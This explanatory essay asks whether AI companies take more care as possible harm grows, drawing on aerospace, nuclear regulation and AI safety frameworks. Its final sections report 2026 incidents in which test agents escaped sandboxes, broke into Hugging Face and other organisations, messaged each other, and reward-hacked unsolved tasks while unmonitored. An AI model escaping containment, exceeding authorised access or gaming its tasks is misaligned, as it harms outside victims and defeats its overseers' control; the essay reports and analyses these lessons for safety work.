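SpaceX is perhaps the best example of an organisation that tolerates some failures and tries hard to avoid others. Glenn Lightsey, an aerospace engineer, told WBHM's *Failure is an option. Here’s why some new space ventures go sideways* that companies of this kind care less about perfection than about having the resources to try again. SpaceX repeatedly lost Starships in uncrewed tests. Over the same years, it carried astronauts in a different spacecraft, Dragon, on its Falcon 9 rocket. All 17 crews it launched in Dragon between May 2020 and May 2025 came home safely.

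Someone who had seen only the Starship explosions would have expected SpaceX's crewed flights to go much worse than they did. The contrast supports the rational-tolerance view, since the same company under the same chief executive treated expendable prototypes and astronauts very differently.

But SpaceX had already learned from failures it could survive, under conditions close to the real ones, before it carried people. Falcon 9 had flown more than 80 times by then, and had lost a cargo ship in 2015 and a satellite in 2016. A Dragon capsule exploded in a ground test in 2019, a year before the first crew flew. NASA, which was paying for the flights, checked SpaceX's work and required extensive tests, including one of the escape system in flight. Carlsmith doubts that AI developers will get practice of this kind.

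Seventeen safe flights are also weak evidence of a low risk. If each flight had a 4% chance of killing its crew, SpaceX would have had about a 50% chance of completing all 17 without a death. The space shuttle flew 24 missions without losing anyone before the Challenger disaster.

### Grave failures that happened again

Organisations sometimes work hard to avoid repeating a failure that kills people, as the rational-tolerance view predicts, but the exceptions include some of the most closely watched engineering projects in the world.

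Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover. The McDowell News' *Flying High, Low Risk* mentions both crashes among the events that led people to question the safety of flying.

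After the first crash, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration reminded pilots how to respond and Boeing began work on new software, but the aircraft kept flying. The agency estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft only after the second crash. Boeing had started to learn from the first crash, but it and the agency wrongly judged that they had enough time to finish the fix.

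NASA's failures followed a similar pattern but had different technical causes. Challenger broke up in January 1986 because rubber seals in a booster failed in cold weather. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, and the night before the launch some of them argued against it. Eleazer, in *Launch failures*, thinks NASA's managers could not pursue the concern because they needed the shuttle to work.

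His explanation adds to the model of precaution in which a firm spends more as its possible loss grows. People are often least willing to delay the projects where they have the most to lose. If the pressure to avoid delay rises along with the potential loss, higher stakes may lead to little extra care. Companies racing to build the most capable AI are under that kind of pressure.

NASA redesigned the booster joints after Challenger, and the seals never destroyed another shuttle. Seventeen years later, damage from foam destroyed Columbia. Foam had also struck the shuttle on earlier flights that returned safely. NASA had applied the lesson about seals but not the broader lesson that survivable damage shouldn't be treated as normal. That this lesson didn't carry over even within the same programme is a reason to doubt that lessons about chatbots will carry over to superintelligence.

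It also fits Madsen and Desai's estimate of forgetting. If an organisation keeps 89% of its knowledge each year, it has about 14% left after seventeen years. Their figure is an average from a disputed method, so the match may be a coincidence, but even slow forgetting adds up over the long gaps between rare disasters.

These cases are famous because they went wrong, and NASA flew 87 successful missions between the two losses. They show that an organisation can know people may die, have a recent warning, and still fail in a similar way, but they don't show that higher stakes make no difference.

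### Can an organisation switch care on?

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who spent years studying the Challenger decision, called this process the normalisation of deviance. Engineers see something their design did not allow for, such as a scorched seal. The flight returns safely, so they accept a little scorching, and the next case looks only slightly worse than one they have already accepted. In Vaughan's account, people at NASA followed the rules as they had come to understand them, and those rules gradually allowed more damage without anyone deciding to gamble with the astronauts' lives.

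Her account gives reason to doubt that a company will become careful once the danger is serious. The company would have to notice that failures it routinely tolerates are no longer safe to tolerate, and being used to them makes that harder. Experiments have found a similar tendency for people to be reassured by near misses in which luck prevented harm.

The organisational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe write about high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which do dangerous work with few serious accidents. These organisations treat small failures as signs of a wider problem and encourage people to report them. On a carrier, the crew regularly walks the flight deck picking up loose objects, because one stray bolt can wreck a jet engine. Most of these walks don't prevent a crash, but they keep the crew in the habit of looking for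 small hazards.

If care is a habit of this kind, a company that dismisses small failures won't have it when it needs it. The evidence is only suggestive, because researchers mostly chose these organisations for their good records and then described what they did. It is therefore hard to know how many less reliable organisations have the same habits. SpaceX is a partial counterexample, since its tolerance for exploding prototypes did not visibly spread to its crewed flights.

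Nuclear regulators, by contrast, use a graded approach, which matches the strictness of a requirement to the harm that a failure could cause. A small research reactor therefore faces lighter rules than a power station. In the United States, a 2004 rule lets nuclear power stations sort their components by importance to safety and treat the least important ones less strictly. If engineers inspected a canteen's plumbing as closely as a reactor's cooling system, they would have less time for the components that matter more to safety.

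The graded approach shows that an organization can take more care with some systems than with others. Regulators set the grades in advance, and the people who run the cooling system follow strict procedures every day, rather than becoming careful only in an emergency. An AI company could do something similar by keeping separate staff and stricter rules for its most dangerous systems, even if it tolerates more failures in a public chatbot.

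It would first have to know which systems those were. Nuclear engineers can calculate how much radioactive material a reactor will hold before it starts, and that amount limits the harm it can do. AI developers have to test a new model to find out what it can do, and OpenAI's tests of its long-running model missed behaviour that its staff discovered only by using it.

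## Do AI companies take more care as the possible harm grows?

AI companies take far more care over models that could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers than over models that might embarrass them. They have accepted delays, computing bills and annoyed customers to do so. But the delays they have disclosed lasted weeks, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development if it could not make a model safe enough. Companies seem to take more care as the danger grows, until taking more would mean losing their place among the leaders.

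### How a safety framework works

AI companies have their own version of the nuclear regulators' graded approach. They publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set stricter safeguards for more dangerous abilities. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 and that eleven other companies have since followed. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework.

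A typical framework works like this:

1. The company chooses a danger and defines a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model could bring that danger about. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology is a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.
2. Before a release, the company uses automated tests and expert trials to judge whether the model has reached the threshold.
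3. If it has, the company adds stricter safeguards. Some make the model harder to misuse. Others protect its weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards.
4. If the safeguards aren't ready, the model has to wait.

Test results are often unclear, so it matters a lot how a company acts when it is unsure. Anthropic's policy in 2025 required it to add the safeguards unless it could show that the model was far enough below the threshold, which made doubt a reason for caution. OpenAI, by contrast, had gone ahead despite doubt when it approved the flattering GPT-4o, even though its testers were uneasy.

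### Caution without proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it had not determined that the model needed them. It mainly wanted to stop people from using Claude to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Programs called classifiers scan requests and answers in real time and block those that appear to seek or give help with such weapons.

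Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. The weights are a very large file, so a low enough limit gives the company time to notice a theft. If the file were one terabyte, a thief limited to ten gigabytes a day would need 100 days to copy it.

Anthropic deliberately kept its measures against misuse narrow. They targeted universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get a model to answer a long series of dangerous questions. They were not meant to stop someone from extracting a single widely available fact, such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic concentrated its effort on the worst outcome, as the rational-tolerance view predicts.

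Anthropic described the drawbacks of the safeguards only in general terms, as moderate extra computing and some harmless requests blocked by mistake. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had managed the safeguards "at reasonable costs". It gave no figure for delay or lost sales.

Two months after Opus 4's release, OpenAI made a similar choice with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm. It then did the same with GPT-5's reasoning model. The cost of these decisions is not publicly known.

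Three months before ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had released GPT-4o with no test for flattery. SpaceX similarly takes more care with its crewed Dragon flights than with Starship. But Dragon has a record of safe flights, whereas nobody knows whether anyone would have used these AI models to make a weapon if the safeguards had been weaker, so the AI case is better evidence that companies took more care than that the care prevented harm.

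OpenAI bore larger costs over GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. Its framework has a level above High, called Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it:

- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

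On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level, a view it had come to the night before. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model for risky actions whenever it worked as an agent. This may have been the first public case of a leading AI company slowing work on a model specifically because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

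Eleven days later, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many Astra workloads were still on hold. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the work it covered. OpenAI did not give a total cost in dollars. It restarted its largest planned training run on August 28.

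On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. In one test, the model had found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. In another, it had built an attack that could take over a computer when someone opened a file in a web browser. OpenAI decided to release Astra anyway, but to limit its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. It warned other customers that safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. OpenAI was therefore giving up some early business and goodwill, though it published no estimate of either.

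Twenty-five days passed between the first warning and the announcement that Astra was fit to release. That is a meaningful delay in a fast-moving industry, but still a short one. The framework was not the only reason for it, because OpenAI had also paused some of its training for two weeks in response to its agents breaking into another company's systems in July. OpenAI also had a selfish reason to be careful with Astra, since a model that can break into well-defended systems could break into OpenAI's own. A harder test would be a danger that mostly affects other people and takes years to prevent.

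### Companies as their own examiners

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, judged Astra against it, and decided that its safeguards were good enough. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other safeguards behind the model's refusals, so the remaining 8.5% of attempts would not all succeed. OpenAI also promised to let government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model.

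Such judgements matter more when tests give no clear answer. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, whose results were also ambiguous. Trials like this take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.

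The people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold may also prefer one answer. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause. This gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it, which Williams and Freund list among the company's own reasons for changing the policy. Stricter requirements don't necessarily make a framework safer if the company that must meet them also decides whether they apply.

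A model would have crossed Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like." Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped that threshold in a new version of its policy and kept only a much higher one, for a model able to compress two years of AI progress into one.

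The old threshold may simply have been a bad one, but an outsider could easily conclude that Anthropic changed it because a model was about to cross it. In the company's defence, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting to be sure that the threshold required one, and the new policy has a separate category for sabotage.

The launch of Opus 4 raises a similar doubt. The month it adopted ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protecting the model's weights from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal them, and that people who wanted a weapon were more likely to find a jailbreak. This is plausible, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the company was correcting a badly written rule or relaxing one it was about to fail.

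### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if it couldn't build the safeguards in time. The version of the policy that took effect on February 24 removed the commitment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 whatever its competitors do. It recommends much stronger protections for the most dangerous models, including security that could stop some well-resourced governments from stealing the weights, but does not promise to adopt these on its own.

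The company still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it either loses that lead or can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all its serious competitors can already make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards match theirs. But neither promise applies in a close race with a careless competitor, which is when a company would be under the most pressure to take less care.

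Anthropic gave several reasons for the change:

- If one careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace, and the company that stopped will lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Semafor.
- Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. The thresholds proved too ambiguous for that.
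- Governments had acted slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company may be unable to build the strongest safeguards. A RAND report on protecting weights judged that security against the most capable attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

The company was rewriting the policy because it feared a situation in which its own pause would make the world less safe. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

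Critics replied that people had relied on the pledge. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls the change a broken promise but thinks Anthropic was right to announce it openly rather than quietly break the promise later. He cites evidence that staff had presented the pledge as firm. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

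Hubinger answers that he meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that the lines would never move. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that the company was right to abandon it, but he wants people to hold it accountable for making the promise. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never believed in the policy, and asked only that people stop being surprised when such promises fail.

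Anthropic had already widened the conditions for relaxing its safeguards before 2026. In 2023, it could relax them only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024, it could do so if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little risk. Mowshowitz objects that under the 2026 policy, Anthropic is willing to reach a dangerous threshold first.

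Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to mildly favour it. They never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place, and it now has to publish reports every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. But they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They also argue that a company that blames competition should push harder for regulation than Anthropic has, and that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

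Dropping the pledge doesn't prove that Anthropic is careless. If a pause really would let worse companies take the lead, carrying on could be the more careful choice. But almost any company could make the same argument about almost any danger, and the argument would be most tempting when stopping was most expensive.

The change also fits poorly with the rational-tolerance view. Anthropic built the safeguards for the lower thresholds at a cost it found reasonable, but withdrew its unconditional promise for the higher ones, where the possible harm is greater.

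OpenAI's delay of Astra shows that a leading company can slow down on its own, though the delay lasted only weeks. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks that is right. Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at a serious cost.

### Why a company's motive can stop growing

The rational-tolerance view depends on worse failures costing the company more, which is true only until a failure would cost it everything it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that people who can do more harm than they could ever pay for have too little reason to prevent it and take up dangerous activities too readily.

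The precaution model used for Starship can illustrate how large the effect might be, again with invented numbers. Suppose a failure would do $10 trillion of harm and the firm responsible is worth $1 trillion. On the inverse curve, the best failure rate is about √(c/L), where c is still $1 million and L is what the decision-maker stands to lose.

A society that counted the whole $10 trillion of harm would spend $3.2 billion on precaution and accept a failure rate of 0.03%. The firm counts only its own $1 trillion share, so it spends $1 billion and accepts 0.1%. It saves $2.2 billion on precaution, but the expected harm rises from $3.2 billion to $10 billion.

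The firm is still far more careful than it would be about an embarrassing chatbot, but it stops taking more care once the possible harm exceeds what it is worth. If the harm were $100 trillion instead of $10 trillion, society would want a failure rate of 0.01%, but the firm would still choose 0.1%. A smaller rival worth $10 billion would accept 1%.

Competition widens the gap, because a firm that takes time over precautions loses customers to rivals. The firm counts all of that lost business as a loss, although for society much of it is offset by someone else's gain. If each dollar spent on precaution also loses the firm three dollars of business, the firm will spend half as much on precaution as it otherwise would and fail twice as often.

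The firm also acts on its own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. If it thinks failure is a tenth as likely as it really is, it will spend too little even to protect itself.

| What the decision-maker takes into account | Spending on precaution | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All $10 trillion of harm | $3.2 billion | 0.03% |
| Only the firm's own $1 trillion | $1 billion | 0.1% |
| The firm's $1 trillion, with business lost to rivals | $500 million | 0.2% |
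| The firm's $1 trillion, with the risk underestimated tenfold | $320 million | 0.3% |
| The firm's $1 trillion, with both | $160 million | 0.6% |

In the last row, a firm that responds sensibly to its own incentives and beliefs fails twenty times as often as society would want.

The result depends heavily on how the chance of failure falls as spending rises. If it falls exponentially, at the rate used for Starship, the firm fails once in a million launches, while society would choose a rate of one in ten million. The firm's limited worth then hardly matters, because safety is so cheap.

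If instead nobody knows how to get the failure rate below 20%, extra spending does little for anyone, and the important decision is whether to launch. If success would earn the firm $500 billion, it would expect to gain $400 billion from success and lose $200 billion from failure. It would therefore launch, even though the expected harm to everybody is $2 trillion. Shavell makes this point about dangerous activities.

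### What could make up the difference

Lawmakers could change when a company has to pay for harm. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, up to everything it owns, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell showed that a negligence rule can work better when a company couldn't pay in full, because a company that takes the required care escapes liability.

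Suppose the law in the model requires the $3.2 billion of precaution that society would choose. A firm that ignores the rule spends $1 billion on precaution and runs a 0.1% risk of losing its entire $1 trillion worth, an expected loss of another $1 billion. Negligence therefore costs it $2 billion, less than the $3.2 billion it would spend to obey. On this curve, the firm obeys only if the harm is less than four times its worth, or $4 trillion. The rule improves on strict liability, but the firm would still ignore it when the possible harm is $10 trillion. The rule also works only if a court can determine how much care was enough.

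The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a different remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award extra damages when an AI causes a smaller harm in a way that could have been catastrophic, so that the company pays for the larger risk before a catastrophe leaves it unable to pay.

Suppose a system has one chance in 10,000 of causing the $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the firm expects to pay only $100 million of it. If the same fault has a 1% chance of causing a minor accident, a court would have to add $90 billion to the damages for that accident to cover the remaining $900 million of expected harm, an amount that a firm worth $1 trillion could pay.

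Weil's proposal would make a low-stakes failure very expensive only if it revealed a larger danger. A company would pay no more than it does now for a chatbot's rude joke. However, courts would have to estimate the odds of a disaster that had never happened, and AI companies can't agree on those odds. The remedy would also do nothing about a catastrophe that happened without a smaller accident first, and no court would remain to award damages after an irreversible failure.

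Regulators can act before anyone suffers harm. When a rule delays every company equally, none of them loses customers to a rival by waiting. Anthropic points out that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Such laws make it harder for a company to quietly abandon its framework, but companies that write their own frameworks can still make them weak.

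Staff have some influence too. Anthropic credits its original policy with making the whole company treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. Under its 2026 policy, employees can report violations anonymously, the company promises to protect them from retaliation, and most staff can read unredacted risk reports. People who joined a company because of its promises can also leave when it breaks them, taking skills competitors want. But employees who hold shares lose money from a long pause, like other owners. Habryka notes that some of the senior staff who defended the old policy have become extremely rich.

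Bankruptcy limits what a company can lose, but its executives would not escape an irreversible failure such as human extinction. This gives them a powerful motive for care, which is missing from the model. They will have this motive only if they believe in the danger, and even then competition can turn it into a reason to hurry.

Suppose a chief executive thinks launching her company's AI system now carries a 1% risk of killing everyone, and that waiting a year would cut the risk to 0.1%. She also thinks a careless rival would launch in the meantime, with a 2% risk, and that whichever company launches first will decide what happens to everybody. Waiting would then double her own chance of dying, so she launches. If her rival believes the same about her, he hurries too, although both would be safer if they waited. To wait safely, each would need an agreement or a law that also held back the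 other.

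## What did the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 show?

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by operating a computer itself. In 2026, agents that companies were testing or training broke into the computers of outside organisations. The companies responded with much more disruptive measures than they had taken over embarrassing chatbots. OpenAI paused some of its most important training, yet two months after the worst break-in, another of its agents got onto the internet from an environment OpenAI had tried to seal. These failures did more harm than a rude chatbot but far less than a catastrophe, so they are a fairer test of how AI companies respond to danger than Grok's posts were.

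### What the agents reached

The worst case began in July, when OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models. OpenAI meant to confine the agents to sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access, but they got out. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of servers, took a limited amount of private data, and obtained login details for the company's messaging platform. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that they had also entered four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Dubach added up the daily totals in a report on the attack and counted 17,613 separate actions.

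The agents also got into OpenAI's own network. By July 19 they had administrator access to a group of its research computers. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that OpenAI had lost control of a big part of its computing infrastructure. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products or customers' data.

Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations during similar tests, the company reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At one of them, Claude Opus 4.7 took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software online, where 15 real systems ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from it to get further into the company's network. An unreleased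 research model broke into a third company's application.

The victims could change their passwords, but they could not make copied data private again. These failures fall between low-stakes and high-stakes ones because they did lasting harm to a few organisations, but everyone involved could try again.

### Who knew what, and when

A company can ignore a lesson only if it has had the chance to learn it, so it matters when each company found out about a failure and when everyone else did.

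| Event | When it happened | When the company knew | When it was public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models enter three organisations | From April | July 23–24 | July 30 |
| Incident with Google's Gemini | May | Unclear | September |
| OpenAI agents in training get onto the internet | May 26 | Late May (one team) | August 26 |
| OpenAI agents reach an Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | August | By late October |
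| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19–20 | July 16 (attack), July 21 (OpenAI's role) |
| Agents in tests by the UK AI Security Institute act without authorisation | July 25–28 | Unclear | By September 20 |
| Meta's agents enter outside systems | Unclear | By August 5 | August 5 |
| Another OpenAI agent in training gets onto the internet | September 20 | Same day | By September 26 |

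The attack on Hugging Face has two public dates because the company announced it before knowing whose agent was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later, after Hugging Face had already told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face had cut off the agents on July 13, six days before an alarm prompted OpenAI to investigate. That alarm concerned odd activity in OpenAI's own systems, so OpenAI would probably have caught the agents even if Hugging Face had missed them.

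Other incidents went unnoticed for weeks or months. Anthropic took about three months to discover its earliest breach, and the two affected organisations it had contacted by July 30 had not detected theirs. OpenAI took at least six weeks to find that its agents had accessed the Medicare portal. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised for the unintended access to Australian government sites and admitted that the company had responded badly, according to The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения*.

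### Repeats and coincidences

Before July 21, no other company could have known that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked somebody. So the Gemini incident in May and the Claude breaches that began in April don't show that Google or Anthropic ignored a public lesson. The companies were building agents with similar abilities, so it isn't surprising that several had trouble in the same few months. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern.

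Anthropic learned quickly from OpenAI's disclosure. Two days after it, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its past test runs for similar incidents. By the next day it had found all three, which involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. This is good evidence against the claim that AI companies don't learn from each other. Anthropic searched voluntarily, and two of its victims would not otherwise have known about the incidents.

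Searches like this also make the record look worse. OpenAI reviewed its agents' activity after July and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In late September, Parekh (2026) relayed an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Many of these may be trivial. A rising count may mostly reflect that people have started looking, as with American airlines, whose reported incidents once doubled while flying became safer.

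OpenAI's staff knew more than the public did before July 21, so that date is the wrong dividing line for OpenAI itself. In late May, one team saw agents getting onto the internet from environments where this was not allowed, and leaving messages for one another. On July 5, OpenAI opened a security incident after agents had overloaded a shared internal service. The leaders who handled it did not know about the messages or understand what they meant. Their staff closed the gaps they had found and the tests resumed, but by July 8 the agents were back online, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

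The Hugging Face break-in therefore repeated an earlier failure at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings, and OpenAI agrees that some should have led to an earlier response. The Medicare case also came about three weeks after that team's observations. If OpenAI had stopped the training runs in late May to find out how agents were getting online, it might have prevented both.

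The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran its tests from July 25 to 28, after OpenAI's disclosure. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. No barrier failed in these runs. OpenAI, whose models were involved, explained that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access to make conditions closer to a real attacker's. The institute had also switched off the filters that block hacking, to measure what the models could do.

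The people running those tests could have known from OpenAI's announcement that an agent might attack systems outside its task, but they had only a few days to act on it and were not an AI company. The runs are therefore better evidence that agents will overstep when they have the chance than that companies forget earlier failures.

Cross also dates Meta's case to July or August, but gives the same dates for Anthropic's case, which began in April. That makes it hard to tell whether Meta's agents acted before or after other companies had reason to be on guard.

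OpenAI's September incident is the clearest repeat of a failure that was already public. As in the earlier incident at OpenAI, an agent got online from a supposedly closed environment, even though the company had since spent weeks on security to prevent this. The agent reached an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reported that OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop it.

### How far the causes matched

*“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) distinguishes between cases that news reports often treated as one story. It separates OpenAI's agents, which broke through a barrier, from Anthropic's, which went through an opening somebody had left by mistake. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, written by someone who works in computer security, draws the same distinction. It argues that the cases still show that telling an agent where it may go is no substitute for infrastructure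 that keeps it there.

Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but this was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that runs such tests for Anthropic. When Claude reached real systems, it mostly treated them as part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. OpenAI, however, calls its own agents' behaviour misaligned.

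This account suits Anthropic, and one of the incidents doesn't fit it well. Opus 4.7 attacked the same organisation in four runs. In each, it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on, and in two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. The newest of the three models stopped once it realised its target was real. Anthropic takes this as a hopeful sign but says it would need more tests to be confident. Even if a model's age made no difference and exactly one of the three stopped, it would be the newest a third of the time.

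Irregular's tests also let OpenAI's models onto the public internet through a misconfiguration, according to OpenAI. Counting this as another company failing in the same way would count one supplier's problem twice. But the incident suggests that AI companies rely on the same few outside suppliers, so a single mistake can affect several of them.

The technical causes of OpenAI's July and September incidents seem to differ. In July, agents used previously unknown software flaws. A Reuters report published in The Straits Times attributes the September incident to a configuration error, although The Geek reports that OpenAI could not establish the exact route. But both incidents resulted from OpenAI's decision to leave its closed environments with some outside connections and rely on those connections being secure. After July, OpenAI removed some of them but kept others for jobs such as logging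 and checking identities, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. When OpenAI later had agents attack the remaining connections, the agents found weaknesses in almost every one.

Another cause common to both companies was that many of the agents were stuck, and neither company had given them a good way to stop. The July test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the break-in, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved before. Claude also went looking elsewhere in two of the three incidents after it had trouble reaching its intended target.

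OpenAI calls the agents' search for answers elsewhere reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Its post shows a well-known example from a decade earlier, in which an AI playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. That low-stakes failure foreshadowed the more serious one in 2026 and had the same cause, which makes it a better example of an early warning than anything that connects Tay with Grok. Unlike in the chatbot scandals, companies had been trying to solve the problem, and OpenAI says it has worked hard on finding and fixing such shortcuts.

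The second common cause was inadequate monitoring. OpenAI had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and it used them on many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. It estimates that the August version of these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. Anthropic likewise says that monitoring its test records in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

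Both companies also protected their tests less well than their products. OpenAI found that its agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. The tests left those out to measure what the models could do without restraint. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which would not have made the agents less capable. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important.

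This is nearly the reverse of a graded approach. A company understands a model least while still testing it, yet the models being tested had the fewest safeguards. Anthropic has since concluded that test environments need the same security as any other system its models run in. The mistake also matters for iterative deployment, which is meant to catch what tests miss, because in July the tests themselves caused the harm.

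### What the companies gave up

OpenAI dealt with the flattering GPT-4o in four days by restoring the older version, which meant giving up one update. It gave up much more after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI wrote in August that it had immediately stopped using its frontier models in research clusters for work in which they could run code. It locked away the model that had led the attack and moved staff to security and alignment. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, which was 39 days after it had traced the break-in to its own agents.

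The second pause began on September 20 and lasted 11 days. It covered both reinforcement learning on OpenAI's frontier models and the company's internal use of them, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Between July 20 and October 1, one of the two pauses was in force for about 25 of 73 days, although they did not stop the same work.

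OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. On November 18, OpenAI still gave it as an example of a model it was holding back, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This may be the most telling of OpenAI's decisions, because delaying a product loses sales as well as time. OpenAI failed to make this kind of decision over GPT-4o.

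Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, the day it found signs that Claude had been online. It later paused some training, tightened security and reorganised, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Neither company has said what these measures cost.

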